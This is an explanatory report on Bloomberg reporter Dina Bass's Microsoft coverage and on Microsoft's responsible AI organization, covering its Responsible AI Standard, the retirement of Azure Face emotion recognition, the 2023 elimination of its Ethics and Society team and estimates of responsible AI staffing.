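# Dina Bass's Reporting on Microsoft's Responsible AI Organization

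## Dina Bass's Microsoft beat and the company's responsible AI bodies

Dina Bass is a technology reporter at Bloomberg News in Seattle who covered Microsoft for about 25 years. Late in that period, Microsoft set up an internal organization to police its own artificial intelligence, then added generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request, to its main products. Microsoft uses the term Responsible AI for its work to make AI systems fair, reliable, safe, private, inclusive, transparent and accountable. The Office of Responsible AI, led by Natasha Crampton, writes the company's AI rules and reviews high-risk uses. A separate Ethics and Society team of designers, engineers and philosophers helped product teams apply the company's principles until Microsoft eliminated it in March 2023. The newsletter Platformer was the first to report the team's elimination.

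Bass began covering Microsoft in 1999, during the dot-com boom. Her first interview with an executive was with Satya Nadella, then a Microsoft vice president, and fifteen years later she broke the news that he would become chief executive. Her editors, Sarah Frier and Jillian Ward, recalled this in a memo of March 6, 2025, which Roush (2025) shared on the trade site Talking Biz News in *Bass to take on AI beat, Ford to cover Microsoft for Bloomberg*. They also credited her with the first reports that Microsoft would pay $70 billion for the game company Activision and that the US Federal Trade Commission would challenge the purchase. Such memos are flattering, but these examples give a fair idea of her job, which was to report on appointments, acquisitions and regulators, ideally before other journalists did.

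The same memo announced her move to a new beat on AI infrastructure, the data centers and chips on which large technology companies were spending tens of billions of dollars. Brody Ford, who already covered Oracle, Salesforce and other business software companies, took on Microsoft as well, alongside Matt Day. According to her speaker biography for RAISE Summit, a technology conference, Bass had also been Bloomberg's Seattle bureau chief and had written about AI software, cloud computing and local startups. The reprints on Fortune's *Dina Bass* page include a March 2024 story on Microsoft's hiring of Mustafa Suleyman for its consumer AI division and a December 2025 article, with Rachel Metz, on the energy that AI reasoning models consume. Ethics is one of several subjects she has covered, and not the largest.

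### Bass's reporting on AI ethics

Some of her most relevant work concerns other companies. In early 2021 Bass co-wrote stories about Google, whose AI ethics research group was in turmoil. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the group, had left in December 2020 after executives demanded that she retract a paper critical of the company's technology or remove the Google authors' names from it. On February 18, Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* that Google was putting its responsible AI teams under one executive, the engineering vice president Marian Croak. Megan Kacholia, who had dismissed Gebru, would no longer oversee the researchers. In the video announcing her appointment, Croak acknowledged that the field was unsettled, asking, "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?"

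Google fired the other co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, the day after the reorganization. On April 6, Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021) reported in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* that Samy Bengio, who had managed both women and whom they considered an ally, had resigned. The reporters worked from his farewell email to staff, which Bloomberg had obtained.

A much longer investigation, Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, went back to the group's origins and drew on more than a dozen current and former employees and academic researchers. One episode is relevant to any company that sets up ethics staff, because the group's expertise and public reputation gave it no authority over another unit's product. In spring 2020, Gebru wanted to use public data from Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, to check whether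 Waymo's system detected pedestrians equally well whatever their skin tone. Google's lawyers asked the researchers to talk to Waymo first, Waymo employees asked why they were interested in skin color, and the meetings dragged on for months. The study eventually went ahead, but Waymo kept the right to decide whether the researchers could publish it. Waymo said it wanted any conclusions to be reliable and accurate, and Google pointed to the hundreds of people it had working on responsible AI.

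Bass's best-known work on AI ethics came two years later and involved no inside sources. For "Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse" (2023), Bass and Leonardo Nicoletti, a data visualization reporter, tested Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions. They wrote generic prompts for seven high-paying occupations, such as lawyer and doctor, and seven low-paying ones, such as janitor and fast-food worker. According to *Stable Biases*, a summary on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, they generated 300 faces for each occupation, or 4,200 faces. Images of people associated with crime brought the total above 5,000. The reporters then compared the race and gender of the people depicted with US government data.

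In *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023), a Marketplace radio interview with both reporters, Bass said that women made up about 3% of the "judges" in the images. The actual share of American judges who were women was 34%. Nicoletti said that lighter-skinned men generally filled the powerful, well-paid jobs, while women and people with darker skin appeared more often in low-paid ones, and people with darker skin appeared more often in images related to crime.

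Bass acknowledged that the program learned from images from all over the world, while the reporters compared its output with American figures. That weakens the comparison, though it seems unlikely to account for a drop from 34% to 3%. The program's makers told the reporters that every AI model has biases representative of its training data. Nicoletti added that the internet, where the data came from, is more skewed than the real world, and Bass mentioned research suggesting that algorithms amplify bias as well as absorb it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because it compared the images with the labor market and not with the training data. The mechanism hardly matters to someone who never sees a female judge in a slide deck, but the headline of *Stable Biases* refers to amplified bias "in its training data", which goes further than the test does.

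The four people credited on the article, Nicoletti, Bass, Chloe Whiteaker and Jillian Ward, were finalists for it in the visual storytelling category of the 2024 Gerald Loeb Awards for business journalism (Bloomberg Media, *Bloomberg News Is Nominated for Six Gerald Loeb Awards*, 2024). The article also won a technology reporting award from the Online News Association, jointly with a later Bloomberg investigation of GPT, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT.

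The Online News Association's *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems* describes that later test. Bloomberg put names distinctive of different demographic groups on equally qualified résumés and asked GPT to rank the candidates for one of four real job postings. For a financial analyst post, GPT ranked names distinctive of Asian women first more than twice as often as those of Black men. The bias changed with the job, and for a human resources role GPT favored women's names.

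Stories like these don't give Bass's own verdict on Microsoft. A beat reporter follows one company closely and reports what a document contains, what a person close to events described, and how the company responded, whereas a columnist argues a case. Grant and colleagues, for example, wrote that Google "dismissed" Gebru, and in the same sentence reported that she called it a firing and Google called it accepting her resignation. The choice of verb and story still involves judgment, but the reporters include the competing accounts alongside it.

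In the Marketplace interview, Bass gave slightly more of her own opinion. She called it "a real concern" that AI models might worsen existing inequalities, since synthetic images will make up a growing share of all images and could lead to what she called a downward spiral. She also worried about police departments using such tools to make pictures of suspects. But she attributed the remedy, building safeguards while a product is in development instead of after its release, to the ethicists she had interviewed.

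### Who advises, writes the rules, decides and builds

Microsoft responded to the problem Croak described by creating bodies to settle on definitions and write them down. The first was an advisory group, the Aether Committee (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research), which the company established in 2017. Researchers led the committee, and their task was to work out what these issues "really mean for the world", as Crampton put it in Microsoft's *Seven things to know about Responsible AI*. Their work led to the six principles Microsoft adopted in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability.

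The Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft established in 2019, exists largely to turn principles such as accountability into guidance engineers can use. Crampton compared the office to what the company already had for privacy, accessibility and security, and recalled spending a lot of time on what each principle means in practice. The result was an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, whose first version also dates from 2019.

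The Responsible AI Council sits above the Office's daily work. It was in place by May 2023, when Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023) covered a post in which Crampton named committed leadership as one of three essentials. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the Council. Its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and the business functions, and it holds quarterly oversight meetings, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

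In rough terms, Aether advises, the Office writes the rules, the Council sets direction and provides executive backing, and the product teams build. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an article about the company's internal IT projects, compares the Office to a compass and says the Council has "its hands on the steering wheel". Smith and Scott can make a reluctant division comply, which a committee of researchers could not. But Scott is also executive vice president of AI, so one of the Council's two leaders has a large stake in releasing AI products.

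The people who link the Council to the engineers usually have another main job. Each division has a corporate vice president and a division lead for responsible AI, and each organization within it has "champions", employees who serve as local experts. According to the article on internal projects, a team designing an AI system registers it in an online portal, with a description and the name of the champion who should review it. The team's answers determine which requirements apply. The team also completes an impact assessment, which records the system's intended uses, the people affected and the possible harms. Before launch, it completes a longer release assessment with details of its data, the potential harms and its remedies for them. If the system uses generative AI or involves a sensitive use, experts from the Office, security and privacy join the review.

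The Office comes closest to individual decisions when it handles sensitive uses. These involve systems that could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's examples include software that decides who gets health care first and cameras in public spaces that might deter people from assembling. Product teams must report such uses to the Office. The 2026 report calls what they receive in return "guidance" and the program as a whole "oversight", but neither word implies the power to veto a project. A project that has cleared all its requirements and reviews can go live, but that doesn't cover what happens when a division wants to ship over the Office's objections.

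### Crampton and the Office in 2026

Crampton is a lawyer, originally from Auckland. She worked on copyright, privacy and internet safety at law firms in Australia and New Zealand, then spent seven years at Microsoft's subsidiaries there, helping customers in heavily regulated industries move to the cloud. She next became lead counsel to the Aether Committee, according to UN Global Compact, and then set up the Office. Asia Tech x Singapore's *Natasha Crampton* dates her time as the company's first Chief Responsible AI Officer from 2019. Her legal background suits an office that turns principles into requirements, and probably helps explain why Microsoft's approach looks so much like legal compliance.

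The Office also contributes to debates about new AI laws and standards. Crampton has said that her job includes tracking AI regulation and helping Microsoft develop its positions, and she has served in a personal capacity on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. She therefore oversees Microsoft's internal AI rules while helping shape its views on government regulation. Both roles draw on the same knowledge, and a company that already runs impact assessments can tell legislators what they involve. But it also has a reason to prefer laws that resemble its own procedures.

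By 2026 the Office was handling far more work than in its early years. From July 2025 to June 2026 it took in more than 450 sensitive-use cases, nearly a quarter of the just over 1,900 it had received since 2019. More than 30% of the new cases involved agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Over the same twelve months Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. These figures don't show how often a review changed or stopped a product. In 2025 the Office also added an Emerging Technologies program to give teams early advice on capabilities that formal policy does not yet cover, such as a system's memory of past conversations.

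Microsoft gives two slightly inconsistent accounts of the Office's place in the hierarchy. According to the article on internal projects, the Office reports "into the Microsoft Board of Directors". In the 2026 report, Microsoft says only that its responsible AI leaders "regularly engage" with the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Regular meetings with a committee let directors follow the work, but a reporting line would also let Crampton take a dispute with the executives on the Council to the board.

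The work of Microsoft's Trusted Technology Group includes accessibility, digital safety and human rights. Teresa Hutson, a corporate vice president, apparently led the group in June 2025, when she and Crampton signed the announcement of that year's transparency report (Hutson and Crampton (2025), in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*). Jenny Lay-Flurrie seems to have taken over since then. She signed a post of October 27, 2026 on Microsoft's *Responsible AI* blog as "VP, Trusted Technology Group", and a news item that the site Finglobe reposted identifies her as the group's head. Lay-Flurrie joined Microsoft in 2005 to work on Hotmail and Bing and has led its accessibility efforts since 2016, according to Disability:IN's *Jenny Lay-Flurrie*. The joint signature of 2025 suggests that the Office of Responsible AI works closely with the group and may even belong to it, though a shared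 byline is weak evidence that the office reports to the group.

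## The Responsible AI Standard and the withdrawal of emotion recognition

The Responsible AI Standard is Microsoft's 27-page rulebook for AI products. The first version was internal. Microsoft published the second in June 2022 and said the same day that it would withdraw software that was supposed to read people's emotions from their faces (Microsoft, 2022). The withdrawal is probably the clearest public example of the Standard affecting a product already on sale.

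### From principle to requirement

Former staff have said that the company's six principles were hard to apply on their own, and the Standard is an attempt to make them specific. Each principle has one or more goals, 17 in total. A goal is an outcome that a product team must secure, such as human oversight of a system, and its requirements are the steps the team must take. Seven goals also come with recommended tools and practices for particular steps. Nine goals apply to every AI system. Whether the other eight apply depends on what a system does or which other company policies cover it.

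The detail is uneven. Privacy, security and inclusiveness get one sentence each, referring teams to rules Microsoft already had. Fairness gets eight pages.

The first fairness goal is that a product should work about equally well for different demographic groups. The first step is to "identify and prioritize demographic groups, including marginalized groups, that may be at risk" of worse service. For speech recognition, a team might list speakers from a particular region, and then older speakers from that region, since the Standard covers combinations of factors as well as single ones. The team checks whether its data includes these groups and collects more where it falls short. It chooses a measure, such as the error rate, and sets any minimum performance level for all groups and a maximum gap between them. It then tests the system, reconsiders the design where results miss the targets,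 and publishes the remaining gaps for customers. The recommended tools include Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for measuring how a model performs across groups.

Microsoft learned this procedure from a failure in its speech-to-text testing. In March 2020 an academic study found that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. In the post announcing the Standard, Microsoft (2022) admitted that its pre-release tests had not accounted well enough for the variety of people's speech. The company brought in a sociolinguist, tried to collect better data, and wrote the approach into the Standard.

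The Standard sets no numerical targets. Teams choose their own, and a team that misses them can document "justifiable factors", such as background noise, that account for the gap. The requirement is therefore only as strict as the team and its reviewers make it, though a single threshold for everything from spell-checkers to hospital software would be hard to defend.

### How a product moves through the process

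A team typically starts its impact assessment while it is still deciding what the product is for. The template that Microsoft (2022) released with the Standard has space for the intended uses, possible harms and expected benefits, as well as how the system will solve the problem, how complex the task is and how much control people will keep.

The accompanying guide from Microsoft (2022) uses the fictional example of a system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital. Its intended uses are allocating beds and scheduling nurses. The team then considers other ways people might use it, such as an insurer refusing to pay for a stay longer than the prediction, or staff turning patients away when the system predicts a full ward. Both are unsupported uses, meaning foreseeable uses that the team has not designed or tested for, or that Microsoft advises customers to avoid. Hacking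 the system to change nurses' shifts counts as misuse.

Next, the team checks whether any use is sensitive or restricted. A use is restricted if the Office of Responsible AI has placed specific limits on it, and the Office periodically updates its list of restricted uses. These categories overlap with the earlier ones, so an insurer's refusal to pay is both unsupported and sensitive. In the example, all the uses are sensitive but none is restricted, and the team reports the system to the Office.

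The team also has to match harms to goals. Patients on low incomes may have a history of short stays because they could not afford longer ones. A model trained on those records could predict short stays for similar patients, who might then not get a bed. The team assigns this harm to the fairness goal on allocating resources, and plans to compare results across groups and redesign the system if it finds a disparity. For another prompt in the guide, teams imagine "a very negative news story about the system".

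Development can begin only after the designated reviewers have given the required approvals. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

Missing a target does not automatically stop a launch. If a team misses one under the goals on human oversight or on making a system's output understandable, it consults its reviewers, and the Office if the use is sensitive, then writes a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed". The Office has more power if a sensitive use calls for its own evaluation and the system cannot meet the criteria. In that case, the Office will "decide how to proceed". This provision is the closest thing to a veto in the 2022 text, and it is stronger than the "guidance" Microsoft usually describes. The text does not specify whether a division's executives could appeal to the Responsible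 AI Council.

Finally, the team writes documentation for customers. For a platform service, which other companies build into their own products, this must include a Transparency Note covering the system's capabilities, limitations, intended uses and evidence of accuracy. In the current note for its face analysis service, Microsoft says it has not tested the service heavily on people under 18 or over 65. It also advises customers not to use the service where people have no choice about enrolling. Customers would struggle to discover the testing gap on their own, but it is largely up to them to act on both the disclosure and the advice.

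### The Azure Face decision

That service, Azure Face, lets a developer's software send a photograph to Microsoft and get back an analysis, which in 2022 could include a guess at the person's emotional state. Hill (2022), in the New York Times article *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’*, reported that activists and academics had argued for years that such software could be biased, unreliable or invasive. Kate Crawford, a prominent critic, had examined the limits of emotion recognition in her 2021 book *Atlas of AI*, as Gizmodo noted. Companies had already used this kind of technology to monitor job applicants during interviews, according to Mui (2022) in Fortune.

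On June 21, 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the features that predicted emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. In the announcement, Crampton used emotion as her example. Experts inside and outside the company had told Microsoft that scientists did not agree on a definition of "emotions" and that inferences from faces did not generalize reliably across uses, regions and demographic groups. They had also raised privacy concerns.

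The scientific objections fall under the Standard's "fit for purpose" goal, which requires evidence that a system solves the problem it is meant to solve. Teams must document how well a model's output represents the intended concept. The Microsoft guide gives smiling as an example of a mismatch: "Emotion is an internal state, while smiling is not." A program could detect every smile correctly and still fail to identify who was happy. More photographs would not fix this if their labels only recorded what somebody thought each face expressed.

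This argument is much weaker for the other six features, since whether a man has a beard, for example, is not scientifically controversial. Sarah Bird, a product manager in Microsoft's Azure AI unit, gave a different reason in Microsoft's companion post, writing that customers could use predictions of sensitive attributes to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. Annette Zimmermann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told VentureBeat that Microsoft was dropping the features simply because it might have no control over their use. Her explanation sounds more cynical than Bird's but is quite close to it, because a company that cannot see what its customers do with a prediction has a good reason to stop selling it.

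Microsoft kept facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person, but put it under a policy called Limited Access, with separate rules for new and existing customers.

| Azure Face features | New customers from June 21, 2022 | Existing customers |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair, makeup | Unavailable | Could use them until June 30, 2023 |
| Identifying a person or verifying an identity | Had to apply for access | Had until June 30, 2023 to get approval |
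| Locating a face and detecting head pose, blur or glasses | Open to all | Open to all |

Limited Access also covered celebrity recognition in two other Azure services, speaker recognition, and the professional features of Custom Neural Voice, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition*. Custom Neural Voice, which makes synthetic copies of real voices, was the model for the policy. After a sensitive-use review, Microsoft had already restricted who could buy it and added technical checks to confirm that the speaker was taking part.

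To get access to facial recognition, a customer must submit a form, choose from a list of approved uses, and work directly with a Microsoft account team. The last requirement probably excludes many small developers, whatever their purpose. Microsoft decides at its "sole discretion" and may ask customers to verify their information again later. Fortune reported that Uber was using the technology to check that drivers matched their accounts. Unlike a company scoring applicants' expressions, Uber needed approval for a feature that remained on sale.

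### The exceptions

Crampton's promise was narrower than some headlines suggested. She wrote that Microsoft would not provide "open-ended API access" to emotion recognition (an API lets outside developers use a service in their own software). Andrew McStay of the Emotional AI Lab pointed out in *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* that the retirement covered only Azure Face. Microsoft had promised to analyze other systems that infer emotion carefully, but not to stop work on them. McStay cited a 2020 Microsoft patent for scoring meetings partly on participants' expressions and physiological states, and wondered whether Azure Face had been "an easy win", since the product did not work and was damaging the company's reputation. He wanted a halt across the whole company, but he welcomed guidance more concrete than the usual corporate principles.

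Microsoft also kept the withdrawn capabilities for some accessibility products, including Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to people with visual impairments. Microsoft's control of these products reduces the danger that somebody will use a prediction to reject a job applicant. But the scientific objection that a face is poor evidence of what a person feels still applies. If it is right, the app would need to describe an expression without inferring an emotion from it.

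The retirement has since become less complete, at least in Microsoft's documentation. A 2026 copy of the developer documentation describes only emotion and gender as "retired". Age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup are "limited", and a customer with a "responsible use case" can email the Azure Face team to request them. The Transparency Note still describes all seven attributes as retired from general-purpose use. The two descriptions might be compatible if Microsoft grants very few requests, but a customer who read only the note would not learn that they could apply. Emotion recognition, for which the scientific case for retirement was strongest, remains retired.

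### Changes to the Standard since 2022

In 2023, Microsoft added specific requirements for generative AI to its 2022 rules. It rebuilt the rules in 2024 with new policies for developing and deploying models and an internal tool that collects the Standard's requirements in one place, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

The European Union's AI Act prompted some of the changes. Before its first bans took effect in February 2025, Microsoft surveyed its engineering teams to find existing systems that might fall under them. The Office created new restricted uses to match the bans, which gives outsiders a partial view of the restricted list. Microsoft also changed its contracts to prohibit customers from using its AI services for social scoring.

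Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), submitted in April 2025 to a reporting scheme hosted by the OECD, keeps the distinction between restricted, sensitive and unsupported uses. It also covers a newer policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, for models that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out major cyberattacks, or automate expert work such as AI research. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk under this framework that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. The 2022 Standard is less firm, because discontinuing a system is only one of the options when evidence shows that it does not suit an intended use.

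The larger revision came in 2026. Mitchell (2026) reported it on September 2 in *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks*. The new Standard has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for other companies' AI applications that it deploys. The developer chapter sets core requirements for each type of technology (models, platforms and finished applications) and further requirements for particular scenarios, such as agents. One set of scenario requirements, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, covers chatbots that remember users and hold open-ended conversations. It requires measures to prevent humanlike behavior and help users avoid "emotional entanglement", with stronger protection for young people.

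More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the revision, according to Microsoft's 2026 transparency report, and the company analyzed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. The new structure should make it easier to add a rule for one kind of product without rewriting the rest. Microsoft has described this version at length but does not seem to have published its text.

### What an outsider can verify

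The 2022 Standard is public, but it is no longer the version in force. Microsoft removed internal links, references and examples before releasing it. The blank impact assessment and many Transparency Notes are also public. Azure Face customers could check directly whether the service still predicted emotion.

The decisions made under the rules are much harder to see. Microsoft does not routinely publish completed impact assessments, and it reports a yearly count of sensitive-use cases without saying how many it refused. It also doesn't say in its public descriptions of Limited Access how many applicants it turns down. The company has described how its rules changed Custom Neural Voice and Azure Face, which is good evidence that the rules can affect a product. But Microsoft chose those examples, and they can't show how often teams succeeded in arguing against an objection.

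Certification offers some independent checking. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) says the company holds certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. Such an audit examines whether a company has a working management system, but it does not publicly review individual launch decisions.

Journalism could fill part of the gap, but no article about the Standard itself can be credited to Bass. The nearest Bloomberg story, Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024), covered the company's first transparency report and noted that more than half of the 400 worked on responsible AI full-time. Those figures also came from Microsoft. Finding out how a disputed review ended would require a source inside the company or a leaked document.

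## The end of the Ethics and Society team in 2023

In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated its Ethics and Society team. The article, *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023), drew on inside sources, a recording of a staff meeting and the text of an internal memo. The team had only about seven people left, but Microsoft cut it while rushing to put OpenAI's models into its products.

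### What the team did

The Office of Responsible AI writes rules for the whole company, while Ethics and Society worked with the people designing particular products. A former employee told Platformer that designers would read the Office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team showed them how, and wrote rules where Microsoft had none. Even a detailed rulebook like the 2022 Standard mostly covers harms that people have already thought of.

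The team was largest in 2020, when it had roughly 30 employees. It included engineers, designers, psychologists and ethicists, according to Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*, the post in which the team released a public toolkit for product developers. One of the tools was a card game called Judgment Call.

Players of Judgment Call choose a real or fictional product and list the people it affects, including those affected indirectly or left out. They then draw cards for a stakeholder, an ethical principle and a rating (Everyday Ethics' *Judgment Call The Game*). Each player uses the cards to write a review of the product from that stakeholder's point of view, describing the harm it could do (Civic Tech Field Guide's *Judgment Call*). Someone who draws a job applicant, fairness and a low rating might complain that hiring software rejected her because of a gap in her résumé. The game can't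 establish whether or how often the software would do this, but it gives the designers a reason to check while changes are still easy to make.

By 2022, the team was also studying the risks of using OpenAI's technology across Microsoft's products. One memo concerned Bing Image Creator, which makes images with OpenAI's DALL-E system. In tests, a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works." The researchers warned that complaints from artists could damage Microsoft's brand. They thought few artists had probably agreed to let their work be used as training data, and they objected to OpenAI's terms, which gave users full ownership of the images they created.

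The memo suggested blocking living artists' names from prompts and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's own work to anyone who searched for that artist's name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it released the tool in a handful of countries in October 2022. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes. The team seems to have been able to recommend changes but not require them. Its concern about training data was reasonable, since Getty Images sued the maker of a rival image generator over the same issue in February 2023.

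### From 30 people to none

In October 2022, Microsoft reorganized the team and cut it to about seven people, moving most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, corporate vice president of AI, explained the decision in a meeting, and Platformer obtained the audio. He said pressure from Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella was "very very high" to get OpenAI's latest models, and the ones after them, to customers "at a very high speed."

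One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying that the team had always worried about Microsoft's negative effects on society and that these were significant. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," he answered, saying the pressures had not changed. He also told the staff that the team was not going away but "evolving", and that more of the work would move into the product teams.

The recording is the best evidence in the story because it captures an executive explaining the reorganization to the people it affected, apparently without expecting his words to be published. He said the reason was speed. One of the two executives he named, Scott, also co-led the Responsible AI Council. The recording does not show why Microsoft dismissed the remaining staff five months later.

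The company-wide layoffs came in between. *Microsoft and Amazon just began cutting 28,000 jobs combined* (Bass, Day and Soper, 2023) reported in January 2023 that Microsoft would cut 10,000 jobs, less than 5% of its workforce. Nadella said growth was slowing after the pandemic. People familiar with the matter told the reporters that the cuts had reached the HoloLens headset business and the video game division. Microsoft still planned to hire in strategic areas such as AI. The article did not mention Ethics and Society, whose remaining members still had their jobs, but it reported that notices would continue for several months.

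On March 6, Montgomery told the remaining members on a Teams call, billed as a "business critical update", that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. Hein (2023), in *Microsoft Cuts AI Ethics and Society Team as Part of Layoffs*, reported that Platformer published the news on March 13. Hein dated the team's dismissal to January, when the wider layoffs began, but its members were not told until March. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, credited Platformer with the story in Fortune's newsletter the day after it was published.

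Members of the team told Platformer that seven people had already been too few to carry out their plans, and that Microsoft's leaders had lost interest in long-term thinking as the company tried to ship AI tools faster than its rivals. One employee thought the closure left a basic gap in the design of AI products and said, "we've exposed the business to risk and human beings to risk." Platformer did not name these employees, and people who have just lost their jobs or colleagues are likely to rate the team's work highly, but the recording and the memo don't depend on their opinion.

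### Microsoft's reply

In its March statement to Platformer, Microsoft said it was committed to developing AI safely and responsibly "by investing in people, processes, and partnerships that prioritize this." It said that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting the principles into practice. It also thanked Ethics and Society for "trailblazing work". Later that month, a spokesperson told Fortune that "hundreds" of employees worked on AI ethics and that the company had been building this work into its engineering processes since 2017 (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*).

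Natasha Crampton gave a fuller answer on May 1 in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). She wrote that a "single team or a single discipline" could not meet the company's objectives, so Microsoft had spread the work across the company through its division leaders and champions.

Crampton said that in 2022 Microsoft had invested in the team responsible for its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, and had moved Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams that needed their expertise. Microsoft then made "the hard decision to wind down the remainder", which affected seven people. She said the decision reflected Microsoft's experience of which structures worked best, and she promised to hire more people and assign more of them to responsible AI full time.

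Mackie observed in *Microsoft Said To Be Hiring for 'Responsible AI' Efforts* that the post largely confirmed Platformer's reporting. The remaining disagreement is about motive. Crampton didn't mention the layoffs or pressure to ship. But Montgomery had told the team in October, before the bad press, that its work would move into the product groups, so her explanation wasn't invented afterward. Meta made a similar argument about its Responsible Innovation team, which it disbanded in September 2022. It told Fortune that it had reassigned most members to product teams.

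Crampton's argument for spreading the experts across product teams is a good reason not to rely solely on a central team, but a much weaker reason to do without one, particularly as Microsoft kept central bodies for writing rules and reviewing high-risk uses. Thirty people could not have advised every product team at a company with more than 200,000 employees, and a specialist who sits with the designers hears about a bad idea early. But that specialist also works for a manager with a launch date, and may never learn that another division has the same problem.

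### What the staffing figures can show

To support her argument, Crampton said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI in May 2023. Of these, 129 did so full time, and the rest had it as "a core part of their jobs." A year later, in its first transparency report, Microsoft put the total at over 400, more than half of them full time. It said the group had grown by 16.6% in the second half of 2023, which implies about 408 people.

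More than half of the 408 staff, or at least 205, worked full time. The number of full-time staff therefore rose by at least 75, while the total rose by only about 60. Some part-time staff must have switched to full time, or left while full-time staff joined. Crampton had promised more full-time staff, and by these figures Microsoft added them.

That does not mean it replaced what Ethics and Society had done. Bloomberg Law noted that the additions included existing employees as well as new hires. An engineer already at Microsoft who takes on some responsible AI duties can therefore raise the total. More than 50 of Microsoft's 140-odd champions joined that program in 2023. According to Microsoft, the full-time growth was in shared infrastructure, red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and checks on whether products were ready to launch. This work is useful, but red teaming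 and launch checks need a system to test, whereas Judgment Call was meant for people still deciding what to build.

Some of the team's work may also have survived without showing in the totals. A former Ethics and Society member in a design team might be doing much the same job as before, and might be among the 400. Seven people are only 2% of 350, so "nearly 350" could be accurate with or without the whole remaining team. It would be more informative to know how many product teams got help from an ethics specialist before they started building, and how often they changed the design as a result, but Microsoft does not seem to have published either number.

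### The 4% estimate

The Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) estimates that the responsible AI staff made up "at most" 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce. The advocacy group assumed that the 400 people on that staff were equivalent to 300 full-time positions, then divided 300 by 7,133, the number of AI employees the data company glass.ai had counted at Microsoft in March 2023.

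The group did not explain the figure of 300. It would fit 200 people working on responsible AI full time and the other 200 spending half their time on it, but Microsoft has not said how much time the second group spends. The staff figure is also from the end of 2023, while the glass.ai count is from March. Crampton's figures from May 2023 are a better match for that count.

| Responsible AI staff | Assumed time of part-time staff | Full-time equivalents | Share of 7,133 |
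|---|---|---|---|
| 400, with 200 full time | Half | 300 | 4.2% |
| 400, with 200 full time | A quarter | 250 | 3.5% |
| 350, with 129 full time | Half | About 240 | 3.4% |

The estimated share stays between 3% and 5% under any of these assumptions. If Microsoft's AI workforce grew during 2023, as the Center for AI Policy presumed, the later share would be lower. Some responsible AI staff work in policy or sales and may not be among glass.ai's 7,133, so the true share of AI employees could be lower still. The estimate is a fair rough guide to scale, but it is harder to interpret because nobody has established what percentage would be enough.

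The group's criticism of what these people do is less reliable. It quoted a line about "accelerating scientific discovery in natural sciences" as an example of the responsible AI team's work. In the transparency report, that line describes a goal of a Microsoft program that gives academic researchers access to AI models. The group also complained that the report doesn't contain words such as "catastrophe" and "weapon", but Microsoft committed in the report to outside red teaming of highly capable models, covering biosecurity and cybersecurity. The group was right that the report did not reveal how many people worked on extreme risks.

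### Bloomberg's coverage and later cuts

Bloomberg's May 2024 story on the growth to 400 mentioned the earlier cut alongside the new figures. Bloomberg Law reported that Microsoft had "dissolved" the team amid layoffs across the industry that "gutted" trust and safety teams at companies including Meta and Google. This account is blunter than Crampton's, but it links the cut to the layoffs rather than to the pressure Montgomery had described. Neither Bloomberg Law's version nor a newspaper reprint has a byline, so the story can't be credited to Bass.

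Bass does not appear to have covered the team's elimination in 2023. Fortune's list of her reprinted articles for that spring includes nothing about it, but Fortune reprints only some of her work, so the list isn't conclusive. Her story of March 7, the day after the Teams call, was about a ChatGPT-powered tool for company budgets. She was writing about the same push into AI, and the issue of Platformer that broke the news linked to two Bloomberg stories with her byline, one on AI's energy use and the other on the supercomputer Microsoft had built for OpenAI.

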